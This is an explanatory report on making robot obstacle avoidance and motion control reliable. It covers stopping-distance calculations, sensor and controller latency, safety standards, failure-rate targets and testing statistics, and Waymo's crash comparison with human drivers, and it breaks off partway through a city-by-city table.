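# Making robot obstacle avoidance and control reliable in all conditions

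## How robots sense, plan and move around obstacles

Obstacle avoidance is a robot's ability to detect things in its way and move without hitting them. Motion control is its ability to make its wheels, legs, rotors or joints carry out the movement its software has chosen. Warehouse carts, four-legged inspection robots, delivery drones and robots with arms need both, and now do both well in ordinary conditions. They still fail in unusual conditions, such as when a floor is wet or a glass door stands where the map shows an opening, and much of the work of making robots reliable goes into these cases.

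A failure is any event in which the robot collides, loses control, or cannot finish its task without human help. A robot's operating conditions are the places, weather, light, speeds and traffic in which its maker says it will work.

### Once round the loop

A robotic cart carrying goods across a warehouse, for example, repeatedly reads its sensors, estimates its position and surroundings, plans a path, chooses its next motion and drives its motors. Roboticists call this cycle the sense-plan-act loop.

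Most carts carry a laser scanner (lidar), which sweeps a beam around and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The simplest scanners cover one flat slice of the room, perhaps at shin height, and miss a table top above it. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the open-source navigation software now known as Nav2, notes that early museum-guide robots relied on flat maps and could hit things outside the mapped plane. Many carts therefore add a depth camera, which measures a distance for every pixel. Wheel encoders count the turns of the wheels, and an inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation.

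The cart estimates its position in two steps. It first adds up its wheel turns, which gives a smooth short-term estimate that drifts over time. It then corrects the drift by comparing its laser scan with a stored map. The robots in *The Marathon 2* did this with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the robot's position, shifts each one by the measured motion, and favours those for which the current scan best matches the map. This works as long as enough laser beams reach walls and other fixed objects without being blocked by a crowd.

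The cart stores its surroundings in a costmap, a grid in which each cell holds the cost of driving there. The software widens every obstacle by the size of the cart so that the planner can treat the cart as a single point. Macenski and colleagues also let old measurements fade, so that a person who has walked away does not remain on the map as an obstacle. By default, Nav2's *Costmap 2D* treats space that no sensor has observed as free, which is convenient in an open hall but a poor assumption at a blind corner.

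A global planner then searches the grid for a short route to the goal. A local controller uses the newest obstacle data to pick the speed and turning rate for the next moment, and a motor-level loop turns those commands into wheel motion and corrects errors. Nav2's *Controller Server* runs the local controller 20 times a second (20 Hz) by default. *Running Controllers Asynchronously*, a guide to the Robot Operating System (ROS) on which Nav2 runs, gives an example with a motor-level loop at 100 Hz. The table shows how far a cart moving at 2 m/s travels between updates at such rates.

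| Stage | Example rate | Time between updates | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global path (Macenski and colleagues) | 1 Hz | 1 s | 2 m |
| Obstacle map (Nav2) | 5 Hz | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| Short-term motion (Nav2) | 20 Hz | 0.05 s | 0.1 m |
| Motor-level loop (ROS) | 100 Hz | 0.01 s | 0.02 m |

The route can be a second old because it rarely changes that fast and the local controller steers around any new obstacles in the meantime.

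Industrial carts add other safeguards to this chain. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard for driverless carts and forklifts, defines a "virtual bumper" as a non-contact sensor that has one or more detection zones and triggers a stop, or a change of speed or path, when something enters one. On many carts, this sensor can trigger the stop directly, without using the map or the planner. Some designs vary the response with the obstacle's distance. In *An Improved Autonomous Emergency Braking Algorithm for AGVs* (AGVs are automated guided vehicles), the cart slows down for an obstacle in the farthest zone, brakes gradually to a halt for one in the middle zone, and stops at once for one in the nearest zone.

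### How far a cart travels before it stops

The detection zone must be at least as long as the distance the cart needs to stop. Call the cart's speed v, its reaction time t and its braking deceleration a. During the reaction time the cart rolls on at full speed and covers v·t. After that its speed falls evenly from v to zero. This takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking covers v²/(2a). Together:

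d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the cart rolls 0.6 m before the brakes act and another 1.0 m during braking, for a total of 1.6 m. If an engineer sets the detection zone at 2 m to leave some margin, the cart consistently stops 0.4 m short of an obstacle at the edge of the zone.

If someone then mops the aisle and the wet floor halves the deceleration, braking takes 2.0 m and the total stopping distance is 2.6 m. The cart reaches the obstacle while still moving at about 1.1 m/s. The scanner detected the obstacle at the usual distance, the software took the usual time and the brakes closed as they should, but the calculation assumed a level of friction that nothing in the loop measured. To stop within 2 m on that floor, the cart would have had to drive at about 1.7 m/s or less.

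Quantities other than friction can also change. *Stopping the Mobile Robotic Vehicle at a Defined Distance from the Obstacle*, an experiment with a small robotic vehicle, lists the grip between wheels and floor, speed, load and sensor response among the factors that determine where such a vehicle stops. The ISO safety standard defines the floor as a "level, smooth, prepared surface", requires preparation of the zone where the cart operates, and excludes the additional hazards of severe conditions such as extreme climates and freezers. This is reasonable for a standard, but a cart that meets it still depends on people keeping the floor as the engineer assumed.

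Assuming a deceleration of 2 m/s² is not safe for every vehicle. *Firefly*, a 2026 paper on a thermal sensor for factories, cites a forklift that needs up to 2.2 m to brake from 5 km/h on dry concrete. If that distance includes no reaction time, the forklift decelerates at only about 0.4 m/s². The sensor takes about 0.14 s to register a person who enters its view, which adds another 0.2 m to the stopping distance.

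The example also assumes a reaction time of 0.3 s, which real delays can exceed. If an obstacle appears just after each stage in the table has finished its update, the map, the local controller and the motor loop together add 0.26 s. A sensor as slow as the one in *Firefly* brings the total to 0.4 s. An overloaded computer can add more delay, because Nav2 by default waits up to 0.3 s for the obstacle map to finish updating before it computes a new command. At 2 m/s, a cart that keeps following its last command during that wait travels up to another 0.6 m.

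Scanning faster helps only up to a point, because a faster scan measures fewer directions. *Interleaved Sparse–Dense Scanning for Low-Latency Obstacle Detection and 3D Mapping* tested this tradeoff over 100 trials with an obstacle 30 cm wide and 60 cm away. Scans of three and five points missed the obstacle too often, but scans of seven or more points found it every time. A narrower obstacle, such as a table leg, would need more points at the same distance.

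Engineers can measure stopping distance directly. In the University of Lincoln's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), testers place an obstacle in the robot's path and record the time from detection to the start of the stop, the braking time and the final gap. They run the test at least five times. ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, likewise defines stopping distance from the moment of detection. A robot that detects an obstacle late can therefore still score well on reaction time, and the delay shows up only in the final gap. Trials on a dry floor also don't show how the robot stops on a wet one. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead of a cart moving at 2 m/s, the cart cannot stop in time on either floor, so it needs to slow down before it reaches the shelf.

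### Legged robots, drones and robots with arms

A cart on a level floor can usually stop, and it is usually safe once it has stopped.

Stopping is a less dependable way to keep a legged robot safe. A four-legged robot can stand still, but when running it may need several more steps to stop, and each needs a foothold. A two-legged robot has to balance even while standing, and if its motors lose power it falls, possibly onto someone. Legs also change what counts as an obstacle. A legged robot can step onto a kerb that would block a cart. However, a patch of ice that a laser scanner measures as free floor may be the most dangerous thing in the scene.

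A drone must keep flying or land. Its control loops are nested, as PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show for a widely used open-source autopilot. The outer loop corrects position, and the innermost corrects the drone's rate of rotation. These loops need fresher data than a cart's do. Most PX4 drivers sample the motion sensors 1,000 times a second and publish the result 250 times a second, while the navigation software runs much more slowly. The stopping formula still applies to horizontal flight, but the braking force comes from tilting the rotors. A drone that tilts by 20 degrees while holding its height decelerates at about 3.6 m/s² in still air, and a tailwind reduces that.

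Stopping the motors is therefore not a safe response to every fault. When a drone loses its data link, PX4 can make it hold position, return, land or switch off its motors, among other options listed in *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*. For most faults, the drone first holds position for a set time so that the pilot can notice and take over, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can also switch off the motors when the battery runs low, but its *Battery Failsafe* guide calls this "a dangerous option that should not be used in most cases". Holding position also has limits, because it drains the battery and needs a working position estimate, which may be what has failed.

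A mobile manipulator is a robot that moves through its surroundings and carries one or more arms. The term includes humanoids and drones with arms. A cart can avoid every solid object, but an arm that takes a box from a shelf has to grip the box firmly enough to hold it without crushing it, while avoiding the shelf post beside the box and the person behind it. A grid of free and occupied cells cannot represent these requirements, so the software also needs a record of which contacts the robot may make and with how much force.

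An arm also makes a mobile robot harder to stop safely. ISO defines a truck's speed as that of the fastest moving point of the truck and its load. Every point on a cart driving straight moves at the same speed, but if a base drives at 1 m/s while its arm swings the hand forward at 1 m/s relative to the base, the hand moves at 2 m/s, and braking the wheels alone does not stop it. Freezing every joint can leave the hand pressing on whatever it has just hit, or a heavy load hanging far enough out to tip the base. Engineers cannot settle all of this in simulation, because physics simulators can misrepresent contact forces and soft surfaces (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, *Which AI for robotics?*, 2025).

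### Collision, loss of control and getting stuck

A count of failures is of little use unless readers know which kinds of failure it includes. A collision occurs when a robot hits something it should have avoided. A loss of control occurs when the robot's motion no longer follows its commands, as when wheels skid, a legged robot falls or a drone tumbles. A robot is stuck when it has hit nothing and is still under control but cannot finish its task without a person's help.

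The wet floor can lead to any of these, depending on how engineers respond. If they do nothing, the cart may skid into a shelf. If they lengthen the detection zone to 3 m, the cart stops in time, but in a busy aisle it may stop for everyone who passes and never reach the far end. The longer zone improves safety (avoiding harm) but reduces availability (continuing to do the job).

Macenski and colleagues sent two wheeled robots around a 300 m route through a university building, among students, for 22.8 hours and 37.4 miles. The robots had no collisions or emergency stops, but they performed 168 recoveries, about one every eight minutes, in which a robot cleared its obstacle map, turned on the spot or waited. Most recoveries happened because a crowd blocked the way or because the position estimate had become uncertain, typically in long corridors where every stretch looks alike. The researchers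 regard recoveries as a normal part of how a fault-tolerant system works. That seems right for safety, though each recovery also took some working time.

They also report that the robots never failed to complete a navigation task. On rare occasions, however, a student stood exactly on the robot's next waypoint, and someone had to ask the student to move. This took less than a minute in total, and they attribute the problem to the test application, not the navigation software. These incidents count as failures under the definition given above because the robot got stuck, so the same run could honestly be described as having no failures or a few.

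Speed explains part of the clean collision record. The authors capped both robots at 0.45 m/s, although one can drive at 1.0 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. With the reaction time and braking of the warehouse example, a robot at 0.45 m/s stops in 0.19 m on a dry floor and 0.24 m on a wet one. At that speed a wrong assumption about friction costs 5 cm, against a full metre at 2 m/s. Driving slowly is probably the cheapest protection there is against assumptions nobody has checked, but a warehouse pays for it in deliveries. (37 miles is also far too short a distance to reveal how often a rare collision would happen.)

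Software can detect some stuck robots. An example configuration for Nav2 requires the robot to move at least 0.5 m within 10 seconds. This check catches a cart wedged against a pallet, but it would miss one that drives back and forth between two blocked aisles.

### The problem as it stood in 2024

The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) reports that computer vision has improved greatly, but that many of the latest vision systems still make too many errors for a robot that has to work reliably over a long period. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the error rate fell from more than 25% to below 5% in a decade. The roadmap's examples of unacceptable performance include a car that fails to detect a person in front of it 1% of the time, or detects them one second late, and a home robot that misjudges its grip on 5% of objects.

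Such error rates are too high, as the warehouse cart shows. If it meets a hundred people in a shift and fails to detect 1% of them, it misses about one person per shift. With a one-second reaction time, it needs 3 m to stop on a dry floor. The roadmap also pointed to a weakness that a lower average error does not fix. Most vision systems work as if their training data contained everything they will ever meet, but robots regularly meet new things.

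The roadmap called safety the fundamental requirement for control and listed many open problems. Engineers had mathematical tools for keeping a robot within safe limits, but had not solved how to extend them to highly nonlinear robots, robots with many joints, groups of robots and robots that share control with people. Controllers that learn from data needed some form of safety certification, and safety controllers had to run fast enough on a robot's own computer. A full humanoid can have more than 40 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and coordinating them for useful tasks was also an open problem. Contact was another, because a robot's motion can change abruptly when a foot or hand touches something. For robots with arms, the roadmap called for planners that handle travel, reaching and grasping together.

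A year later, Billard and colleagues described a similar gap. They said the classic methods of state estimation and control were developed in structured factories and work less well on unpredictable outdoor terrain or with the variety of objects in an ordinary home. Later sections describe what has changed since.

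## Setting a failure-rate target and the conditions it covers

No test can confirm that a robot is "reliable in all conditions", because the phrase sets no limit on the conditions and doesn't define which failures count or how many are acceptable. Anyone who has to make a robot reliable, or judge whether it is, first needs to replace the phrase with a claim that a test could refute. For the warehouse cart, the claim might be that on floors that allow braking at 1 m/s² or more, among trained staff and at up to 1.7 m/s, the cart hits a person less than once per million operating hours and needs human help on fewer than one delivery in 1,000.

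### Listing the operating conditions

A useful list gives each condition a range that someone on the site can check. "Wet floor" is too vague, but a tester can measure the deceleration that a floor allows. The list for the cart might begin like this:

| Condition | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 5 to 40 °C | Freezers, frost |
| Light | Lit aisles, low sun through the loading door | Darkness after a power cut |
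| Floor | Any surface that allows braking at 1 m/s² | Oil, ice |
| People | Trained staff on foot | Visitors, children |
| Faults | One blocked camera, a low battery | Loss of the brakes |

Faults belong on the list of conditions because a robot with a dirty lens usually keeps operating. Standards already define some of the other ranges. For driverless trucks, ISO's normal climate has a minimum temperature of 5 °C indoors or −20 °C outdoors, a maximum of 40 °C for at most an hour, and altitudes up to 2,000 m, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021).

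The failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the cart has one collision per million hours on dry floors and 100 per million hours on wet ones. It will have about 2 collisions per million hours at a site where the floor is wet 1% of the time, and about 11 where it is wet 10% of the time. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that a program's reliability likewise depends on its environment, and that they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another.

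### Why nobody can test every condition

Ten conditions with five levels each make 9.8 million combinations. Testing each one for a minute would take almost 19 years without a break, and a single pass is weak evidence of how often the robot would fail in that combination.

The list of conditions is also never complete. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driverless cars face a practically infinite number of unusual situations, many of them new combinations of ordinary things. His example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set may contain many people, poles and stop signs and still lack examples of this difference.

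Engineers can restrict the conditions until tests can cover them, or require the robot to behave safely outside them.

ISO mostly restricts the operating conditions. Besides the freezers and extreme climates already mentioned, its truck standard excludes the additional hazards of public roads, areas open to untrained people, strong magnetic fields and explosive atmospheres. Inside the permitted area, the speed limit depends on the surroundings. In an example reproduced by TÜV Rheinland, a truck with more than half a metre of clearance on each side and ahead may drive at its rated speed while its person detection is active. With detection muted, the limit drops to 0.3 m/s and the area counts as a hazard zone. These rules make a truck testable, but they can leave out important events. TÜV Rheinland notes that people who step sideways into the truck's path are out of scope. This excludes the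 person who steps out from behind a shelf.

If the cart must also behave safely outside its operating conditions, its fallback (the simpler behaviour it switches to, such as braking) needs a target for failures per use. Suppose the cart leaves its operating conditions once per 1,000 hours and the fallback fails one time in 100. These failures alone produce a dangerous event every 100,000 hours, ten times the cart's target rate of one per million hours. To meet that target, the fallback can fail at most once in 1,000 uses. A team can test this much more easily than a rate per million hours, because it can stage thousands of oily floors and blocked sensors instead of waiting for them to happen.

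Every time the robot doesn't notice that it has left the conditions the target covers, the calculation must count a failure of the fallback. Koopman considers noticing this an unsolved problem for driverless cars, because systems based on machine learning tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The staged events used to test the fallback must also resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per use for safety-critical software, however good its test results. For most robots, it is sensible to restrict the conditions as far as the job allows, then test the fallback for what remains.

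### Choosing a unit, and separating harm from help

Littlewood and Strigini choose the reliability measure according to what the system does. A failure rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, such as a moving cart, while a probability of failure per use suits a protective device that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency stop. For aircraft controls they suggest a rate per flight, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. The same applies to drones. If one drone makes ten-minute flights, another makes one-hour flights, and both fail once in 10,000 flights, the first has six times as many failures per hour even though its take-offs and landings are no less reliable. For a robot arm that picks boxes, the natural measure is failures per pick.

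Harm and calls for help need separate targets. If the cart makes ten deliveries an hour, one call for help per 1,000 deliveries is one every 100 hours. That is 10,000 times as often as the target allows it to hit a person. A single target of "99.9% success" would allow 10,000 failures in a million hours, and all of them could be collisions.

The help target may also need a limit on time lost. A cart that needs one minute of help every day fails more often than one that blocks an aisle for a whole shift once a month, but it is more useful. Availability, the share of working time when the cart is able to work, accounts for lost time directly.

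### Reference rates from machines, aircraft and drivers

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related machine controls, grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. A safety function is one protective action, such as stopping the cart when its scanner detects a person. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists what a designer must specify for each function, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the permitted response time and what happens if the power fails. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e. According to Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a function at level d has between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 to 10 million hours.

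TÜV Rheinland reports that the 2020 edition of ISO's standard for driverless trucks requires level d for brake control and person detection, and level b for parking-brake control. The truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person. The older European standard required only a signal that would let the truck stop, so makers now have to assess the brakes together with the sensor. The 2023 edition is current, and ISO is drafting a successor.

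ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The previous edition required level d, with a duplicated control structure, for all safety-related controls. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition assigns each function its own default level. The default is level c for an emergency stop, and level d for a stop triggered by a protective device or for keeping the robot below 250 mm/s in reduced-speed mode. A designer may depart from the default after a fuller risk assessment. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview from before the new edition was published, engineers at the automation company describe an alternative that omits the duplicated structure if the function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

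Very weak robots usually need only level b. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for this class as 10 kg, 50 newtons of force and 250 mm/s. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself, does not apply to drones, household robots or service robots in public places, so a maker of home humanoids cannot take a failure-rate target from it.

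Level d allows at most one dangerous failure of a safety function in a million hours. Designers calculate this rate from the expected lifetimes of components, the duplication of channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. It doesn't limit how often a cart will hit someone, because it excludes cases where the equipment works but cannot cope with the conditions, such as a scanner that cannot detect a glass door or brakes that cannot stop the cart in time on a mopped floor. DGUV adds that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, which leaves a gap wherever a neural network is used to detect people in the way. Across a fleet of a thousand carts, each running 6,000 hours a year, a function with the highest failure rate level d allows would fail dangerously about six times in 6 million hours, or six times a year,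 though a failure would cause harm only if someone were in the way.

Aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a single system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. However, the target as they quote it excludes software faults.

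Human drivers are another reference point. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) gives US rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table converts the miles to hours at 25 mph, the average speed the report assumes for a test fleet.

| Reference | What it counts | Rate per hour | One event per |
|---|---|---|---|
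| Performance level d (Keyence) | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| Civil aircraft (Littlewood and Strigini) | Catastrophic failure conditions | Below 10⁻⁹ | More than 1 billion hours |
| US drivers (Kalra and Paddock) | Deaths | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 million hours |
| US drivers | Reported injuries | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 52,000 hours |
| US drivers | Reported crashes | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 21,000 hours |

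The reported human crash rate is too low because drivers don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of about 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a robot that matches today's drivers may be less safe than future drivers. A warehouse that wants a human benchmark would do better to count its own forklift drivers' incidents, using the same definitions as for the robot.

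### How step failures add up

*Fifty Failures a Day* describes a warehouse that runs 1,000 tasks a day. At a 95% success rate, 50 of those tasks fail, and a person has to walk over and sort out each one. If each visit takes five minutes, that is more than four hours of work a day. At 99.9%, the reliability warehouses want, a person makes one visit a day.

A failure-rate target is harder to meet on long tasks. If a robot must complete fifty steps in a row, each with a 99% chance of success, it completes all fifty with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9%, at each step.

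This assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot cannot try again. If the robot can retry a failed step once, with an independent 99% chance of success, each step fails once in 10,000 times and the whole task succeeds 99.5% of the time. But if half of the failures have a cause that persists, such as a torn box that no grip will hold, each step fails about 0.5% of the time and the task succeeds only 78% of the time. Engineers therefore need to measure how often retries work before relying on them.

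The same arithmetic applies to individual control commands. A controller that issues 20 commands a second issues 72,000 an hour, so a target of one failure per million hours allows about 1.4 failures per 100 billion commands. This rate should not be compared directly with an image classifier's error rate, because consecutive camera frames are nearly alike, and a detector that misses a person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. At 20 frames a second, a hundred consecutive misses leave the person undetected for five seconds, while a hundred scattered misses may do no harm.

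### How much testing a target needs

If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np equals 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), and lower if p is higher than 3/n. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The same rule works for hours or miles.

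Showing that a robot fails less than once per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. One robot would need 342 years to log those hours, ten prototypes 34 years, and a fleet of 1,000 robots 125 days. Showing that a fallback fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 3,000 staged trials without a failure.

The two robots that Macenski and colleagues sent around a university building had no collisions in 22.8 hours. By the same rule, the upper bound on their collision rate is 3/22.8 per hour, or one collision every 7.6 hours.

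Once there have been failures, the exact Poisson interval replaces the rule. It assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate. After k failures in an exposure of T hours, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. In terms of the chi-squared distribution, where χ²(q, m) is the value that a variable with m degrees of freedom stays below with probability q:

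lower = χ²(0.025, 2k) / (2T)

upper = χ²(0.975, 2k + 2) / (2T)

For k = 0, the lower limit is zero. The last column of the table uses a one-sided 95% bound, like the 3/n rule, because someone checking a target only needs to know how high the rate could be.

| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Hours needed to show fewer than 1 per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.0 million |
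| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 17.0 million |

A fleet with two collisions in a million hours thus has a true rate between 0.24 and 7.2 per million hours, a thirtyfold range. The familiar approximation, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, puts the lower limit for two events below zero. Kalra and Paddock use it only when they expect more than 30 events.

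Frequent events are much easier to measure. The university robots performed 168 recoveries in the same 22.8 hours, which gives an interval of about 6.3 to 8.6 per hour. (The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because crowds cause recoveries in clusters.)

### The limits of proof by testing

Testing long enough to confirm a failure rate becomes impractical at the rates aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

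Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. Extending that trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. Even for a system that handles one input a minute and that engineers can test at a thousand times its normal speed, a comparable calculation gave 42 years.

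Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. To be much more confident than this, the observer must have had strong reasons for confidence before the test.

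They found the usual reasons weaker than engineers hope. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, their formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives the next one only a 92% chance of success. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so a proof that assumes a dry floor doesn't cover a wet one. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not enough to reach the highest levels. Standards bodies take a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

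Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to cars. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which increases the distances needed. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Crashes of all kinds are more common than fatal ones, so the corresponding distances are only 1.6 million, 51 million and 65 million miles.

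A larger fleet can cover the required failure-free distance sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Waymo's robotaxis have since driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash and injury rates with those of human drivers. However, such a fleet collects this evidence while carrying the public, after the decision to deploy it has been made. Adding up a fleet's hours also assumes that every robot runs the same software in similar conditions. Strictly, the count should restart after each software update, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

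These results do not rule out testing for most robots. Butler and Finelli's argument is strongest for rates below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which they call ultrareliable. The cart's target of one collision with a person per million hours is ten times less strict, and a fleet of 1,000 carts can check it within months. A start-up with ten prototypes cannot check it that quickly, so it has to deploy gradually under restrictions, search for rare failures in simulation, and combine the results with other evidence in a safety case (a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe in its stated conditions).

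### The long tail

Testing also finds faults for the team to fix. How fast these fixes make the robot more reliable depends on how its failures are split between common and rare types. The long tail is the large number of failure types that are each very rare but together cause a large share of the failures.

Suppose a robot can fail in 10,000 ways. The most common type of failure occurs 10 times per 1,000 hours, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. Together, these types cause 97.9 failures per 1,000 hours. Engineers then fix each type perfectly, starting with the most common.

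| Kinds fixed | Failures left per 1,000 hours | Average gain per fix since the row above | How often the last kind fixed occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9 | – | – |
| 10 | 68.6 | 2.9 | Every 1,000 hours |
| 100 | 46.0 | 0.25 | Every 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 0.026 | Every 100,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0026 | Every million hours |

The first ten fixes remove 30% of the failures. After that, removing each further 23 failures per 1,000 hours takes ten times as many fixes as the previous reduction, and each fix deals with a kind of failure that takes longer to show up.

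Real software has behaved similarly. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large software systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Imperfect fixes make rare failures even harder to reduce. Suppose one fix in 100 introduces a new failure that occurs once per 1,000 hours. Each fix then adds an average of 0.01 failures per 1,000 hours. In the model, this hardly matters for the first 1,000 kinds of failure, but it exceeds the gain from each fix after that, so further fixes make the robot less reliable on average. Littlewood and Strigini report that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a long history of fixes. Koopman notes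 that retraining a learned driving system on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it.

Some robots may not have such a long tail. If each kind of failure were half as common as the one before, starting from the same 10 per 1,000 hours, the total would be 20 per 1,000 hours, and fixing the ten most common kinds would reduce it to 0.02. Koopman expects driverless cars on open roads to have a long tail, perhaps too long for training ever to cover. A cart in a closed warehouse may well have a shorter one, which is another reason to restrict the operating conditions.

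A team can tell which case it faces by recording what share of its failures are of a kind it has never seen before. If engineers fixed nothing, about 41% of failures would still be of a new kind after 10,000 hours in the long-tailed model, compared with less than 1% in the short-tailed one. Ranking failures by frequency suits the help target, but for the harm target engineers also have to weigh severity, because one rare failure that crushes a foot matters more than a hundred blocked aisles.

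## What deployed cars, drones and arm-carrying robots show

A start-up with ten prototypes cannot measure how often rare failures happen by itself, but it can learn from robots that already work among the public. To judge a field record, a reader needs to know who counted the failures, which events they counted, how many miles, flights or hours the robots worked, and which conditions the count leaves out. Driverless taxis have the best record by these standards. Investigators have described several delivery drone crashes in detail, but without giving the number of flights that went well. For robots with arms, most of the public evidence comes from demonstrations.

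### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

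Waymo does this calculation itself, but it cannot choose which crashes to include. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires every operator of driverless cars to report crashes, including those with minor damage. It can investigate an operator whose reports look inconsistent. Waymo publishes the report numbers and the miles driven in each city, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. To find the serious crashes, Waymo requests police reports and counts a crash if anyone died or the police classed an injury as incapacitating.

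The human benchmark requires more judgement. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas generally have more crashes per mile. They adjust the number of injury crashes upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. They don't make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

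They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles and the miles of both to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one vehicle and only that car's miles to Waymo's total. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the figure of 1.9 would therefore make the company look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Using the RAND rate given earlier, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, would cause the same error.

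A reduction of 55 serious crashes, or 94.8%, implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The Poisson formula from the previous section gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for a count of three, which is 1% to 15% of the human figure. The true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, provided the benchmark is right. The table divides the crashes by city, using Waymo's published rates.

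| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 2 | 32.6 |
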